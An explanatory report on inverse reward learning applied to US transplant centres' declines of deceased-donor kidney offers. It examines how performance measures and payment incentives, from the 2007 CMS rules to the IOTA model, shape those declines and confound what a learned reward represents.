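# Values and incentives in rewards learned from expert decisions: the case of declined organ offers

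## How organ offers are decided and how rewards are learned from decisions

Inverse reward learning is a family of methods for inferring what people are trying to achieve from the choices they make. The method takes a record of expert decisions and returns a reward function, which assigns a number to every option in every situation so that the expert's choices look like attempts to score highly. The best-known branch is inverse reinforcement learning. Engineers like it because experts often decide well without being able to write down how, and because a computer can apply the reward function to cases the expert never saw.

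Learning rewards from decisions assumes that choices express what the chooser values. Kidney transplantation in the United States is a good place to examine that assumption. Transplant centres decline many donated kidneys, other centres later transplant many of them, and the decisions go into a national record. Regulators and insurers also grade the centres' results. A centre might therefore decline a kidney because of a judgement about the patient, a worry about its statistics or a full operating theatre, and the record can look much the same in each case.

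### The waiting list and the institutions

About 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ at any given time, most of them for a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). Surgeons performed just over 49,000 organ transplants in 2025. Lentine, Smith and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, count 143,982 adults on the kidney list during 2024, including people registered at more than one centre. That year, 27,660 adults received a kidney from a living or deceased donor, 3,743 candidates left the list because they died, and 4,901 left because they had become too sick for surgery.

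Of the kidneys that surgeons recovered from deceased donors for transplant, 29.3% were not transplanted. This is now called non-use, but appears as "discard" in older sources. *The Reality of Kidney Nonuse* (2025), from AOPO, the trade association of the organisations that recover organs, puts the number at 9,266 kidneys in 2024, up 83% in five years. Non-use depends heavily on the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), a score from 0 to 100% that rises with the expected risk of failure. At a KDPI of 85% or more, 69.5% of recovered kidneys went unused. Yet of the kidneys in that band that surgeons transplanted in 2017–2019, 63.6% were still working after five years, compared with 85.1% of those with a KDPI under 20%. This comparison makes high-KDPI kidneys look somewhat better than they are as a group, because it includes only the ones that some centre thought worth taking.

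The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the organ allocation policies and collects the data. It is a public-private partnership overseen by a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). HRSA's *Strengthening organ donation and procurement safety* describes the network as linking all the professionals in donation and transplantation. According to OPTN's *Management and Membership Policies* (2025), the National Organ Transplant Act and a federal regulation known as the Final Rule govern the network, which relies on HRSA's contractors for support.

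A separate body, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), calculates national statistics from the OPTN's data. For example, the donation chapter of the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* gives a figure of 16,989 deceased donors for 2024. The SRTR also publishes results for each centre, which patients can use to compare hospitals. These results are also used in performance measures, the statistics by which a regulator, registry or payer grades a centre.

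Organ procurement organisations (OPOs) find donors, recover organs and make offers to transplant centres, 230 of which performed at least one kidney transplant in 2024. Each OPO is a non-profit with a contract from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) to serve its own territory. *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026), an advocacy piece by the Federation of American Scientists that is sharply critical of OPOs, calls these territories monopolies. CMS also runs Medicare, the public insurer of 61.2% of the adults who received a deceased-donor kidney in 2024. Since July 2025 CMS has run a compulsory trial in which selected kidney transplant hospitals gain or lose money according to their performance.

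### One kidney, from donor to answer

In an invented but ordinary case, a 66-year-old man dies after a stroke, his family agrees to donation, and his kidneys have a KDPI of 87%. The local OPO enters his history and test results into the national computer system. Offers can begin while machines still support the body, before surgeons remove the kidneys, according to *Equilibrium Allocations under Alternative Waitlist Designs* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019), a study of the New York waiting list.

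The *Policies* of OPTN (2024) define a match run as the process that filters and ranks candidates by medical compatibility and the allocation criteria for the organ. Software first removes candidates whose size or blood type is incompatible with the donor, then ranks the rest. For kidneys, the ranking depends mainly on how long a candidate's own kidneys have been failing, including time on dialysis before listing. Candidates also gain points when the transplant hospital that listed them is near the donor hospital, and those whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys get extra priority.

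Some decisions have already been made by this stage. The Alliance, a US non-profit for donation and transplant professionals, explains that centres set acceptance criteria for each patient at listing and can change them at any time. A kidney outside those criteria can be ruled out for that patient without anyone reviewing it. The law also shortens the list for this kidney by requiring centres to obtain a candidate's written, informed consent before the candidate can receive offers of kidneys with a KDPI above 85%. In 2024, only 63.7% of candidates aged 65 or over and 47.8% of those aged 50 to 64 were willing to consider such kidneys.

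The OPO sends out the offer, often to many centres at once. Each centre has one hour to look at the donor's details and enter either a refusal or a "provisional yes". Once the OPO has supplied the required information, the centre whose patient is first has an hour to give a final answer. If that centre refuses, the next patient moves up, and a centre that had entered a provisional yes has 30 minutes to answer after learning that its patient is now first. A centre that misses the deadline can lose the offer to the next patient on the list. OPTN's *Modify organ offer acceptance limits* (2023) notes that one OPO may be trying to place as many as eight organs at a time. These time limits for centres date from the 2024 rule book, and the amendment log in HRSA's *Policies*, which runs to November 2025, lists no later change to them.

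The surgeon or physician responsible for the candidate makes the final decision. A refusal doesn't lower the candidate's rank, because the kidney allocation rules take no account of past answers, so the patient stays on the list and waits for the next offer. The kidney, however, deteriorates as the search continues. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, examined match-run records from 2016–2019 and 2023–2025 and found that 34.5% of the 21,574 kidneys in their test set were not accepted within the first 100 places on the list. They argue that many unused kidneys were probably fit for transplant when surgeons recovered them and deteriorated during the search. If every centre on the run declines, the OPO may let centres update their patients' data, and must then run the match again. Eventually the kidney becomes too old to use, unless the OPO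 has placed it outside the match order, and the Alliance reports that no approved exception currently exists for doing so.

Patients may never hear about the offers declined for them. In *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026), the final rule for the second year of its payment trial, CMS notes that providers are not currently required to discuss offers with their patients. CMS had proposed that hospitals in the trial tell Medicare patients who had waited at least three years, every six months, how many kidneys they had declined on the patient's behalf and why. It dropped the proposal after commenters objected that this would take staff away from care and might confuse or distress patients. The rule still requires those hospitals to review with their Medicare patients, every six months, the kinds of organ each would accept. Patients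 seem to want more. In a survey that CMS cites, 64% of 755 patients said they would like reports of their offers, and 87% thought hospitals should have to inform candidates about them.

Most kidney offers are declined. The number of offers generated by match runs rose from 7.9 million in 2015 to 29.3 million in 2022, according to HealthDay's *Kidney transplant rate increasing but efficiency of allocation system low*. There were fewer than 28,000 adult kidney transplants even in the record year of 2024, so fewer than one offer in a thousand ends in surgery. The offer count exaggerates deliberate refusals because it includes offers of kidneys that no centre wanted. Even so, candidates who died on the waiting list had received a median of 25 offers.

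A Columbia University team addressed this problem by counting only kidneys that were eventually transplanted. Columbia University's *Many Who Die Waiting for a Kidney Had Multiple Offers, New Study Finds* reports that, among 280,041 candidates who received at least one such offer between 2008 and 2015, about 30% died waiting or left the list without a kidney. Science Codex's summary of the study, *Outcomes after donor kidneys declined by transplant centers on patients' behalf*, reports that centres had declined 84% of the kidneys for at least one candidate before another candidate, lower on the list, received them. Some of these refusals were automatic, because the team included offers that a centre's pre-set criteria had screened out, so a refusal in the data can reflect either a surgeon's judgement of that offer or a rule set in advance.

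### What the stated policy asks for

A stated policy is the aims and rules that an institution has published for a decision. For organ offers, the stated policy covers allocation in much more detail than acceptance. The OPTN's rule book has some thirty pages on the order in which kidneys go to candidates. It forbids anyone to let race, sex, religion, political influence or financial status affect allocation, and it requires OPOs to follow the match run. On acceptance, it requires the transplanting surgeon to ensure that the organ is medically suitable, leaves the final decision to the responsible doctor, and requires a centre that accepts an organ and then releases it to explain why. The chapter on organ offers contains no standard for which kidneys a centre should accept.

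Centres use this freedom very differently. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist who studies these differences, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that how quickly patients get a transplant varies about 16-fold between centres. He attributed part of this to experience, since some surgeons are more used to kidneys with extra arteries or from older, sicker donors. Centres also depart from the official ranking among their own patients. Columbia University's *“List Diving” Skips Top Candidates Awaiting Donor Kidneys* describes a practice that researchers call list diving, in which a centre declines a kidney for its highest-ranked candidate and accepts it for someone further down, often with no explanation that an outsider can find.

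A reward learned from the ranking of candidates would more or less reproduce the published allocation rules. Those rules don't specify how centres should answer offers, so a reward learned from the centres' answers must come from something other than the rules.

One might hope that it comes from the intended values, the aims that the decision ought to serve whether or not anyone rewards the decision-maker for serving them. Those aims surely include the good of the patient. They may also include fairness to other candidates and good use of scarce organs, since the designers of the ranking considered both equity and efficiency. Intended values can differ from stated policy. An institution may publish rules that serve its aims badly or, as here, have aims for a decision but publish almost nothing about it.

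### Learning a reward from choices

The basic recipe has two steps. The first is an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. Write $s$ for the situation (this donor, this candidate, this hour), $a$ for an action (accept or decline), and $R(s,a)$ for the reward of taking that action in that situation. The usual assumption is that

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp R(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp R(s,a')}$$

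where the sum runs over all the available actions. An option with a higher reward is more likely, but never certain, so the model can tolerate an expert who sometimes does something odd. Only the gap between the rewards matters. With two options, a gap of zero gives even odds, and a gap of one point makes the better option about 73% likely (for two options this is the logistic curve).

The second step runs the assumption backwards. The rewards are unknown and the choices are on record, so the method searches for the reward function under which the recorded choices would have been most probable:

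$$\hat R = \arg\max_{R} \sum_i \log P_R(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $i$ counts the recorded decisions, and $\hat R$ is the recovered reward.

Suppose a centre accepts 40 of every 100 kidneys from donors under 60 and 10 of every 100 from older donors. The best-fitting reward for accepting a kidney is then 0.41 points below the reward for refusing it when the donor is younger, and 2.20 points below when the donor is older. An older donor therefore lowers the learned reward for acceptance by about 1.8 points. This describes the centre's behaviour well, but the number would be the same whether kidneys from older donors really did badly in this centre's patients or the surgeons only believed they did.

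Organ offers need one refinement, because a refusal leads to more offers. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the standard version for decisions that unfold over time. In the choice formula, a longer-term value $Q$ takes the place of the immediate reward:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The first term, $r(s,a)$, is the immediate reward. The second is the expected value of the next situation, $s'$, discounted by $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1. The log of the sum is a smoothed version of the value of the best option in that situation. A centre can therefore decline a decent kidney without disliking it, if it expects a better one soon.

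Agarwal and colleagues model a candidate as accepting a kidney when its value exceeds the expected value of continuing to wait. Waiting can be worthwhile because the chance of a desirable offer grows with time on the list. As some support for this model, they cite the finding that patients who are less likely to receive future offers are more likely to accept the current one.

Economists were inferring preferences from choices before machine-learning researchers were. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people buy instead of on what they feel, an approach that became known as revealed preference. A shopper who buys apples when they could have afforded pears reveals a preference for apples. Later economists, among them Daniel McFadden and John Rust, turned the idea into statistical models of choice. Kang proves that the economists' model for choices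 over time and a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning are the same model under matching assumptions. The two fields explain differently why an expert does not always pick the highest-scoring option, and records of behaviour cannot distinguish between the explanations. Economists assume that the chooser responds to something the analyst cannot see, while machine-learning researchers assume that the chooser gets a bonus for keeping some randomness in the choice.

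Samuelson's shopper chooses the apples, pays for them and eats them. With a kidney, the doctor usually decides on the offer, the patient lives with the result, and the centre's statistics record it. In a footnote, Agarwal and colleagues say that they refer to the decision-maker as the patient, acknowledge that their data do not directly identify who decides, and call this approach reasonable if each surgeon acts in the best interest of each patient. That may be a fair simplification for their purpose, which is to compare ways of running a waiting list. But it assumes that the recovered reward represents the patient's best interest, which is a problem for anyone trying to find out what that reward represents.

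### What one decline might express

The offer of the kidney with a KDPI of 87% reaches a centre shortly after two in the morning, for a 61-year-old woman who has spent four years on dialysis and has signed the consent form. The surgeon on call declines. There are at least five possible explanations, and the clearest way to distinguish them is to ask what would have had to be different for the surgeon to accept.

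| What the decline expresses | Definition | What would have led to acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's interest | The length and quality of life she can expect, by her own weighing of the two, are better if she waits than if she takes this kidney | A better kidney, or a worse outlook on dialysis |
| The clinician's own values | The weight that the surgeon personally gives to each possible result, with no outside reward for doing so | A surgeon who weighs the same risks differently |
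| An institutional incentive | A gain or loss to the surgeon or the centre that depends on the decision and is separate from the good it does the patient | The end of the penalty or payment, with her prospects unchanged |
| A belief | What the surgeon takes to be true of the kidney, the patient or future offers, rightly or wrongly | Different information, with all aims unchanged |
| A shortage of capacity | No team, bed or theatre is free in the time the kidney has left | A second team or an empty theatre |

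In practice the categories overlap, especially belief and the patient's interest. Sumit Mohan, who led the Columbia work, said in a statement quoted by Healthcare Dive that centres presumably declined these offers because they expected something better for the patient in good time. He allowed that some of the refusals may have been right, but thought that many other patients would have done better with the kidney. If he is correct, the surgeons' aim in those cases was sound but their forecast was wrong. A system that copied the refusals would repeat that mistake, while one that copied the aim and improved the forecast would help patients.

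A clinician's values can also differ from the patient's interest when no money or regulator is involved. Surgeons who have lost a patient during surgery may dread a second death there far more than a slow decline on dialysis, which happens elsewhere and under another doctor's care. The patient might dread the decline more. Nobody rewards the surgeon's caution, so it reflects values rather than an incentive, and changing how regulators grade centres would not affect it.

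Limited capacity at transplant centres causes a problem for inverse reward learning. CMS includes operating room availability among the reasons for declining an offer, and AOPO names centre resources and staff shortages among the causes of non-use. After a change in the allocation rules brought centres many more offers, the Alliance reported fatigue among coordinators and surgeons. The choice formula assumes that the centre could have either accepted or declined. If no operating room was free, the centre could not have accepted, but the method will still treat the refusal as evidence that it placed a low value on the kidney. If shortages affect all offers equally, this mostly lowers the recovered reward for acceptance in general. If they coincide with some feature of the kidney, such as arrival at night or after a long journey, the method will wrongly attribute the refusals to that feature.

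The centre records a reason for its refusal, but that reason only partly explains the decision. According to Science Codex, concerns about the quality of the organ or donor accounted for about 93% of the declined offers in the Columbia study, all of which involved kidneys that other patients later received. A concern about quality is consistent with nearly every row of the table. A poor kidney is bad for the patient, bad for a centre's survival figures, and more frightening to a cautious surgeon, and the surgeon may be mistaken about how poor it is. One commenter on the CMS proposal pointed out that even transplant professionals have trouble attributing a decline to a single reason.

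The only record left of that night is a line of data with a donor, a candidate, a refusal and a code. Pollack and colleagues observe that past decisions show what people did, which may not be what they should have done. An inverse method given many thousands of such lines will return a reward function that predicts the next refusal, perhaps very well. Does that function represent the stated policy, the clinicians' values, the patients' interest or the pressures on the institution? How could anyone tell? And which of these should a system follow when it makes or advises on the next decision?

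## Performance measures and their effect on organ declines

An institutional incentive can explain a refusal only if a failed transplant harms the centre. American kidney centres do face consequences for failed transplants, but these have changed several times since professional peers began grading the centres in 1987. Surgeons who declined kidneys in 2010 worked under different rules from those who decline them today, so a reward learned from many years of records will mix the effects of both sets of rules.

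### From peer review to the threat of closure

The OPTN's Membership and Professional Standards Committee, a group of transplant professionals who review their peers, was the first to grade programmes (a programme is one centre's service for one organ). *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System* (Shepherd, 2021), a briefing for the OPTN board, traces the committee's methods. At first the committee flagged any programme whose one-year survival rates fell in the bottom 5%. In 1992 it added risk adjustment, which compares a programme's results with those expected nationally for the same mix of donors and recipients.

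The network could recommend that the government withdraw a centre's certification, but *Performance Scores and Strategic Choices of Kidney Transplant Centers* (Ng, 2024), an economics working paper, reports that it did so only twice before July 2007. CMS wanted firmer oversight than its own, which had relied on centres' self-reports and patients' complaints. *Medicare Program; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (CMS, 2007) replaced these with explicit expectations for outcomes and tied them to Medicare approval. Since Medicare insures most people who receive a deceased donor's kidney, a programme that lost its approval would struggle to stay open.

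Kasiske, Salkowski and colleagues (2016), in *Potential Implications of Recent and Proposed Changes in the Regulatory Oversight*, set out the test that CMS applied. Every six months the SRTR took the transplants from a window of two and a half years and counted the grafts that had failed within a year of surgery. Call this number $O$, for observed. A statistical model gave $E$, the number of failures expected from similar transplants across the country. CMS cited a programme if three things were true at once:

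$$\frac{O}{E} > 1.5, \qquad O - E > 3, \qquad p < 0.05$$

Here $p$ is the probability that chance alone would produce an excess that large. CMS ran the same test on patient deaths. A programme that failed either test had a "standard-level deficiency". If it had also failed in one of the four previous reports, it had a "condition-level deficiency", which put its Medicare funding at risk.

Suppose a centre has 10 expected failures in the window. Under a simple Poisson model, the usual one for counts of rare events, it would be cited at 16 failures but not at 15. A smaller centre with 5 expected failures would be cited at 10. With numbers this small, one lost graft can determine whether a centre is cited.

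A programme with a condition-level deficiency had 210 days to improve, convince CMS that mitigating factors explained its results, or close. Private insurers read the same reports. Kasiske and colleagues note that an insurer may be reluctant to name a programme with poor results a "centre of excellence", so a hospital could lose contracts because of a bad report even if CMS took no action.

### Deaths that did not count

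If the 61-year-old woman on dialysis had died eleven months after the offer, her death would have counted in $O$ if the surgeon had accepted the kidney for her, but would have changed neither $O$ nor $E$ if the surgeon had declined it and she had stayed on dialysis. According to Ng, CMS did not penalise a centre when a patient died on the waiting list without a transplant. The SRTR published figures on waiting-list deaths, but the OPTN's committee used only survival after transplant to identify weak programmes.

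The one-year cut-off created a second imbalance, because a centre's assessment was the same whether a kidney failed in month thirteen or worked for fifteen years. According to Shepherd's summary, a clinician who commented on the OPTN's later reforms pointed out that a kidney that survives its first year but filters poorly is not a good result, because the patient will probably need another within a year or two.

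In the Columbia study *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes*, Husain, King and colleagues (2019) suggested that this focus on short-term survival might be connected with many centres' reluctance to use less-than-ideal kidneys. This was their interpretation, as they did not base it on a comparison of centres under different rules.

### The rules loosen

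In May 2016 CMS raised the ratio for a condition-level deficiency from 1.5 to 1.85. It explained that programmes might be avoiding usable organs to protect their statistics, and that improving survival nationwide had made the standard harder to meet.

Kasiske and colleagues, who worked for the SRTR, rejected the second reason. They argued that better national results make a citation less likely because the test depends on the number of expected failures. The Poisson example supports this for a centre whose ratio stays the same, since a ratio of 1.6 is enough for a citation with 10 expected failures, but a ratio of 2 is needed with 5. CMS also had a point, because if a centre keeps losing 16 grafts while the rest of the country improves, its expected number of failures will fall and its ratio will rise.

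The new threshold made little difference to kidney programmes. When Kasiske and colleagues applied both thresholds to the December 2015 reports, the old one placed 10 programmes at condition level and the new one placed 8. OPTN (2016) proposed easing its reviews of failed higher-risk transplants, hoping that centres would use more of the high-KDPI kidneys that were going unused.

CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Regulatory Provisions To Promote Program Efficiency* (2019) ended the requirement that centres submit data on outcomes and clinical experience to renew their Medicare approval, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *CMS releases final rule to reduce administrative burden*. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons welcomed the decision in *CMS Removes Outcomes Requirement for Transplant Center Re-approval* (2019). However, the OPTN kept its one-year survival measure, so a centre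 with a bad report could still face peer review, and insurers could still read the report.

### Counting refusals and deaths before transplant

In December 2021 the OPTN board replaced the single survival measure with four measures. OPTN's *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring* gives the definitions and dates. Two of them, in force since July 2022, cover survival in the first 90 days after surgery and from day 90 to the end of the first year. The offer acceptance ratio, in force since July 2023, divides the rate at which a programme accepts offers by the rate expected for similar offers nationally. The pre-transplant mortality ratio, in force since July 2024, does the same for deaths among patients who have joined the list but not received an organ. A programme that crosses the limit on any of the four measures enters review.

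The committee wanted measures that a programme could influence and that would encourage transplantation. It rejected the transplant rate, for instance, because that depends partly on other organisations. It included deaths before transplant because it considered them as important as deaths afterwards.

In principle this corrects the old asymmetry, but the correction is weak for kidneys. When the committee tested its limit for pre-transplant mortality on data from spring 2020, the limit flagged no kidney programmes. Kidney programmes differ little on this measure after risk adjustment. Many of them do not manage the care of their waiting patients, so commenters objected to holding them responsible for those patients' deaths. The committee replied that a programme takes on some responsibility for a patient's survival when it lists that patient.

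The acceptance ratio bears more directly on a refusal, since the centre controls it almost completely. But it compares the centre with other centres. If nearly every centre declines kidneys with a KDPI of 87%, the expected acceptance rate for them is close to zero, and one more refusal barely lowers the centre's ratio. The ratio can therefore show that a centre is unusually cautious, but it can't detect caution shared by the whole country.

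### Paying for transplants

In July 2025, CMS began a compulsory payment trial called the Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model. It selected 103 hospitals, about half of those eligible, by randomly sampling territories. Five of these were veterans' or military hospitals, which CMS has since excluded because Medicare does not pay them.

Each hospital receives a score out of 100, in three parts. The first compares its number of kidney transplants with a target set for that hospital, the second ranks its offer acceptance ratio against the rest of the country, and the third ranks its graft survival. Transplant numbers carry the most weight, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS finalizes 6-year kidney transplant model with concessions to hospital lobby*. Graft survival is worth at most 20 points, and the two parts that reward accepting offers and transplanting kidneys are worth the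 other 80.

A hospital with a score $S$ above 60 receives, in dollars,

$$\frac{S - 60}{40} \times 15{,}000 \times N$$

where $N$ is the number of kidney transplants it performed for Medicare patients. Since July 2026 $N$ has included patients in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. A hospital scoring 40 or less owes CMS up to 2,000 dollars per transplant, and one in between neither pays nor receives. CMS waived the penalty in the first year, so the year that began in July 2026 is the first in which a low score can cost a hospital money.

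A hospital with a score of 80 and 100 Medicare transplants would receive $750,000. If it lost 20 points for poor graft survival, it would receive nothing. Hospitals therefore still have an incentive to avoid graft failures, but they can now also lose the money by turning down too many kidneys.

CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update* gives the current scale for graft survival. Hospitals in the top eighth nationally get 20 points, those just above the median get 13, and those in the bottom eighth get none. The survival rate is the number of grafts still working divided by the number of transplants performed since the trial began, so a failure in the third year also counts.

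CMS scored graft survival without risk adjustment in the first year. For the second year, it proposed its own adjustment, based on a list of donor and recipient characteristics. It decided against the SRTR's method, partly because it feared that method would give hospitals a stronger reason to avoid risk than the alternatives would. Many commenters supported adding risk adjustment, and some warned that without it hospitals might avoid riskier donors and patients to protect their scores. The final rule adopts a modified version of the SRTR's method.

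| Event | CMS conditions, 2007–2019 | OPTN measures, since July 2024 | IOTA, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transplanted kidney fails within a year | Counts towards a citation | Counts towards a review | Lowers the graft survival rate |
| A transplanted kidney fails in its third year | No effect | No effect | Lowers the graft survival rate |
| The centre declines an offer | No effect | Lowers the acceptance ratio | Lowers the acceptance ratio and adds nothing towards the transplant target |
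| A patient dies on the waiting list | No effect | Counts towards a review | No direct effect |

IOTA creates the opposite incentive from the 2007 rules. A hospital might now accept a kidney partly for the payment, so acceptances, like refusals, can reflect institutional incentives.

### What centres did after a bad report

In *The Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume*, Schold, Buccini and colleagues (2013) followed 203 adult kidney centres through six consecutive SRTR reports, from January 2007 to July 2009. Forty-six centres had significantly worse one-year survival than expected in at least one report. These centres later performed an average of 22.4 fewer transplants, while the others performed 7.8 more. The 46 centres also reduced their use of kidneys that had spent a long time in cold storage. The other centres were more likely to raise the share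 of their transplants that used kidneys from older or less healthy deceased donors.

Refused kidneys cannot account for the whole gap of 30 transplants, because transplants from living donors also fell behind, and those do not come through a match run. The low-rated centres also treated fewer privately insured patients, which is consistent with insurers sending their members elsewhere. And a centre where several patients have just died may have real problems, such as the departure of an experienced surgeon, that would reduce its volume even without a regulator. The study shows that volume fell after poor ratings, but it does not establish that fear of the next rating caused the fall.

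*Wait List Removals*, a conference abstract by Schold, Buccini and colleagues, examines removing patients from the waiting list as another possible response to a poor rating. After a poor rating, centres' removals rose by 28.6 per 1,000 patient-years of follow-up, and their transplant rate fell by 11.9 per 1,000. Deaths after removal also fell, by 67.5 per 1,000 patient-years, which suggests that the additional patients removed were relatively healthy. Some of them might have been good candidates for a transplant. As in the study of volume, a centre in difficulty might have changed its list for reasons other than the rating.

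Stith and Hirth (2016), in *The Effect of Performance Standards on Health Care Provider Behavior*, asked whether the penalties improved care. In most markets a poor rating drives customers away, but patients waiting for kidneys far outnumber the kidneys, so that pressure may be too weak to change a centre's behaviour. They argue that even with enforcement, quality may not improve if gaming the measure is easier than improving care. Ng reports that they compared changes at flagged and unflagged centres and found no reduction in deaths after transplant at the flagged ones. This counts against the official hope for the 2007 rules, but it does not by itself show that centres gamed them, because a centre could try to improve and fail.

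### What centres did before a report

CMS published its risk model, so a centre could estimate its own ratio of observed to expected deaths at any time and change its behaviour before receiving a bad report. Surgeons told Ng that centres made these estimates when the rules were new. Ng therefore reconstructed the ratio that each centre could have calculated on the day of each kidney offer between 2003 and 2012.

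Ng kept only offers to the first two patients on each match run, about 285,000 in all, to reduce the influence of other centres' refusals. Ng also left out 2007 as a year of adjustment. The comparison group was centres with a ratio below 0.5, which had little to fear because only 2% of them reached 1.5 by the end of the six-month period. Ng then measured how acceptance changed after the 2007 rules at centres with higher ratios, relative to the comparison group, controlling for patient, kidney and centre characteristics.

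Acceptance fell further the closer a centre was to the threshold. At a ratio of 1.5, it fell by 6.1 percentage points, or 22% of the average acceptance rate. Centres with ratios between 0.6 and 1.2 were more reluctant to accept medium- and high-risk combinations of patient and kidney than low-risk ones. Nearer the threshold, this difference faded and centres became more reluctant to accept combinations at every risk level. Centres that performed few transplants reacted more strongly, which makes sense because one death changes their ratio more.

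This study comes closer than the other studies of the 2007 rules to observing an institutional incentive in individual decisions. It compares more similar cases than studies of a centre's total volume can, and acceptance followed similar trends in the two groups before the rules took effect. Ng presents the result as evidence against the assumption, made by Agarwal and colleagues among others, that a centre has the same aims as its patients.

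The comparison is relative, however, so if the safest centres began accepting more offers after 2007, the others would appear more cautious even if they had not changed. Ng tracked only the ratio for deaths, while CMS also cited centres for failed grafts and required an excess of more than three events. The 22% comes from offers to the first two patients on each match run, so it may not apply to kidneys already declined for hundreds of patients.

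Ng found little change in deaths within a year among all patients who received a first offer, whether or not they were transplanted. The share of kidneys that went unused was also fairly steady over the period. Ng's explanation is that when a centre near the threshold declined a kidney, a centre further down the list with a better ratio accepted it. Kasiske and colleagues had similarly suggested that scrutiny might move transplants from programmes with worse outcomes to those with better ones. If so, the incentive changed who received a kidney more than how many people did. Candidates who were passed over still waited longer, and deaths within a year are a coarse measure of that loss.

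CMS withdrew its threat to Medicare approval in 2019, which allows a rough check on the threat's effect. If the threat had been the main reason for non-use, non-use should then have fallen. By AOPO's count it rose steeply in the five years to 2024, so the CMS rule alone was probably not holding back a large supply of kidneys. Other performance measures may still have contributed, because the OPTN's survival measure and the insurers' use of the reports both continued. The trend is also hard to interpret because a change in the allocation rules sent centres many more offers during the same years. National totals are an equally rough guide to the effect of the offer acceptance ratio. Adult kidney transplants reached a record in 2024, the ratio's first full year in force, yet non-use remained high.

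### Whether risk adjustment protects a centre

Risk adjustment should remove much of the reason to refuse a risky kidney. Let $p$ be the model's predicted chance that a transplant will fail within a year and $q$ the real chance at this centre. Accepting the kidney adds $p$ to the expected number of failures, $E$, and on average $q$ to the observed number, $O$. If $p = q$, the excess $O - E$ does not change on average, however risky the kidney is. OPTN illustrates this with livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which fail about 60% more often than livers from brain-dead donors. The model predicts more failures for a programme that uses many of them, so the programme can lose more grafts and still perform as expected.

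Snyder, Salkowski and colleagues (2016) tested whether this works in practice in *Effects of High-Risk Kidneys on Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients Program Quality*. They found no evidence that transplanting kidneys with a KDPI of 85% or more made a programme more likely to receive a poor evaluation. They also calculated that accepting additional kidneys like those then going unused would not harm programmes' evaluations. Their slides on the same work, *The Effects of High-Risk Donors and Recipients*, add that no programme had been identified solely because of poor results with high-risk donors. Most of the researchers worked for the SRTR and were in effect checking their own model, but one of them, Jesse Schold, had led the study of falling volumes.

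One possible reason that centres near the threshold still became so much more selective is that surgeons see risks that the model does not. CMS lists damaged blood vessels and unusual anatomy in donor kidneys among the factors that better data could add. If the model gives a kidney a 10% chance of failing and the surgeon can see that the chance is 15%, accepting it adds 0.05 to the centre's excess on average. Snyder and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that risks outside the model may continue to deter centres. Their test could not rule this out, because KDPI summarises risks that are already on record.

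Chance matters too. Suppose a centre has 18 failures and 12 expected, a ratio of exactly 1.5, and its surgeon is considering a kidney with a 10% chance of failing, a risk the model predicts correctly. If the kidney works, the ratio drops to 18/12.1, or 1.49. If it fails, the ratio rises to 19/12.1, or 1.57, and the centre receives a citation. On average the ratio falls slightly, so the adjustment is fair. But if nothing else changes, accepting the kidney carries a 10% chance of a citation, compared with 3% for a kidney with a 3% risk of failing and zero for a refusal.

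Snyder and colleagues found that programmes using riskier kidneys don't get worse ratings on average. Ng studied how centres behave when one more death could put them over a performance threshold, and attributes their selectivity to imperfect risk adjustment, in particular to the wider spread of unexplained outcomes among risky transplants. That spread can push a centre over the threshold even when the adjustment is right on average, which partly reconciles the two findings.

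The American Society of Transplant Surgeons didn't trust the risk adjustment. In its comments on the 2021 reforms, which Shepherd summarises, it complained that the expected number keeps changing, so a programme cannot predict whether it will face review. It added that the models omit factors known to affect survival, and that some programmes record their patients' illnesses more generously than others. It proposed a fixed floor instead. A kidney programme would face review only if its unadjusted one-year survival fell below, say, 90%.

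The OPTN's committee answered that the easiest way to stay above a fixed floor is to turn away risky patients and kidneys, and that it could avoid this only by setting the floor so low that dangerous programmes would go unnoticed. The committee seems right about the incentive, but the society's point about predictability also has merit, because a surgeon who can't tell where the line is may be more cautious than it requires.

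### The penalty centres faced and the penalty they feared

Few programmes with a condition-level deficiency ended in termination. Kasiske and colleagues report that between July 2007 and July 2015, 145 programmes across all organs reached the end of the 210 days that followed such a deficiency. Of these, 28 had improved enough to comply and 55 persuaded CMS that mitigating factors explained their results. CMS required 45 to enter a Systems Improvement Agreement, and 17 ended in termination, or about two a year. In the July 2015 reports, 1.7% of all programmes had a condition-level deficiency.

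The test also missed most weak programmes. In simulations by Kasiske and colleagues, the original CMS criteria flagged about 35% of programmes whose true failure rate was more than 1.5 times the expected rate, and about 29% after the 2016 change.

Some caution was reasonable, because even a small chance of closure matters a great deal to the people who would lose their programme. But several sources describe more fear than the rules justified. Kasiske and colleagues say that many programmes believed risky transplants would make their outcomes look worse and lose them contracts and referrals. They call avoiding suitable high-risk transplants for this reason "ill-conceived and ineffective", provided that the model measures the risk. The American Society of Transplantation's *Keeping our "Eye on the Prize"* describes centres that respond to a flag by restricting patients or donors with some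 risk factor, sometimes without checking whether that factor had affected their rating.

Recent bad outcomes may affect surgeons' decisions to decline organs more than the formula used to measure performance. Ng quotes Lloyd Ratner of Columbia, who told the *New York Times* in 2012 that "you can always find a reason to turn organs down" and that after a couple of bad outcomes a surgeon asks why he should take the next risk.

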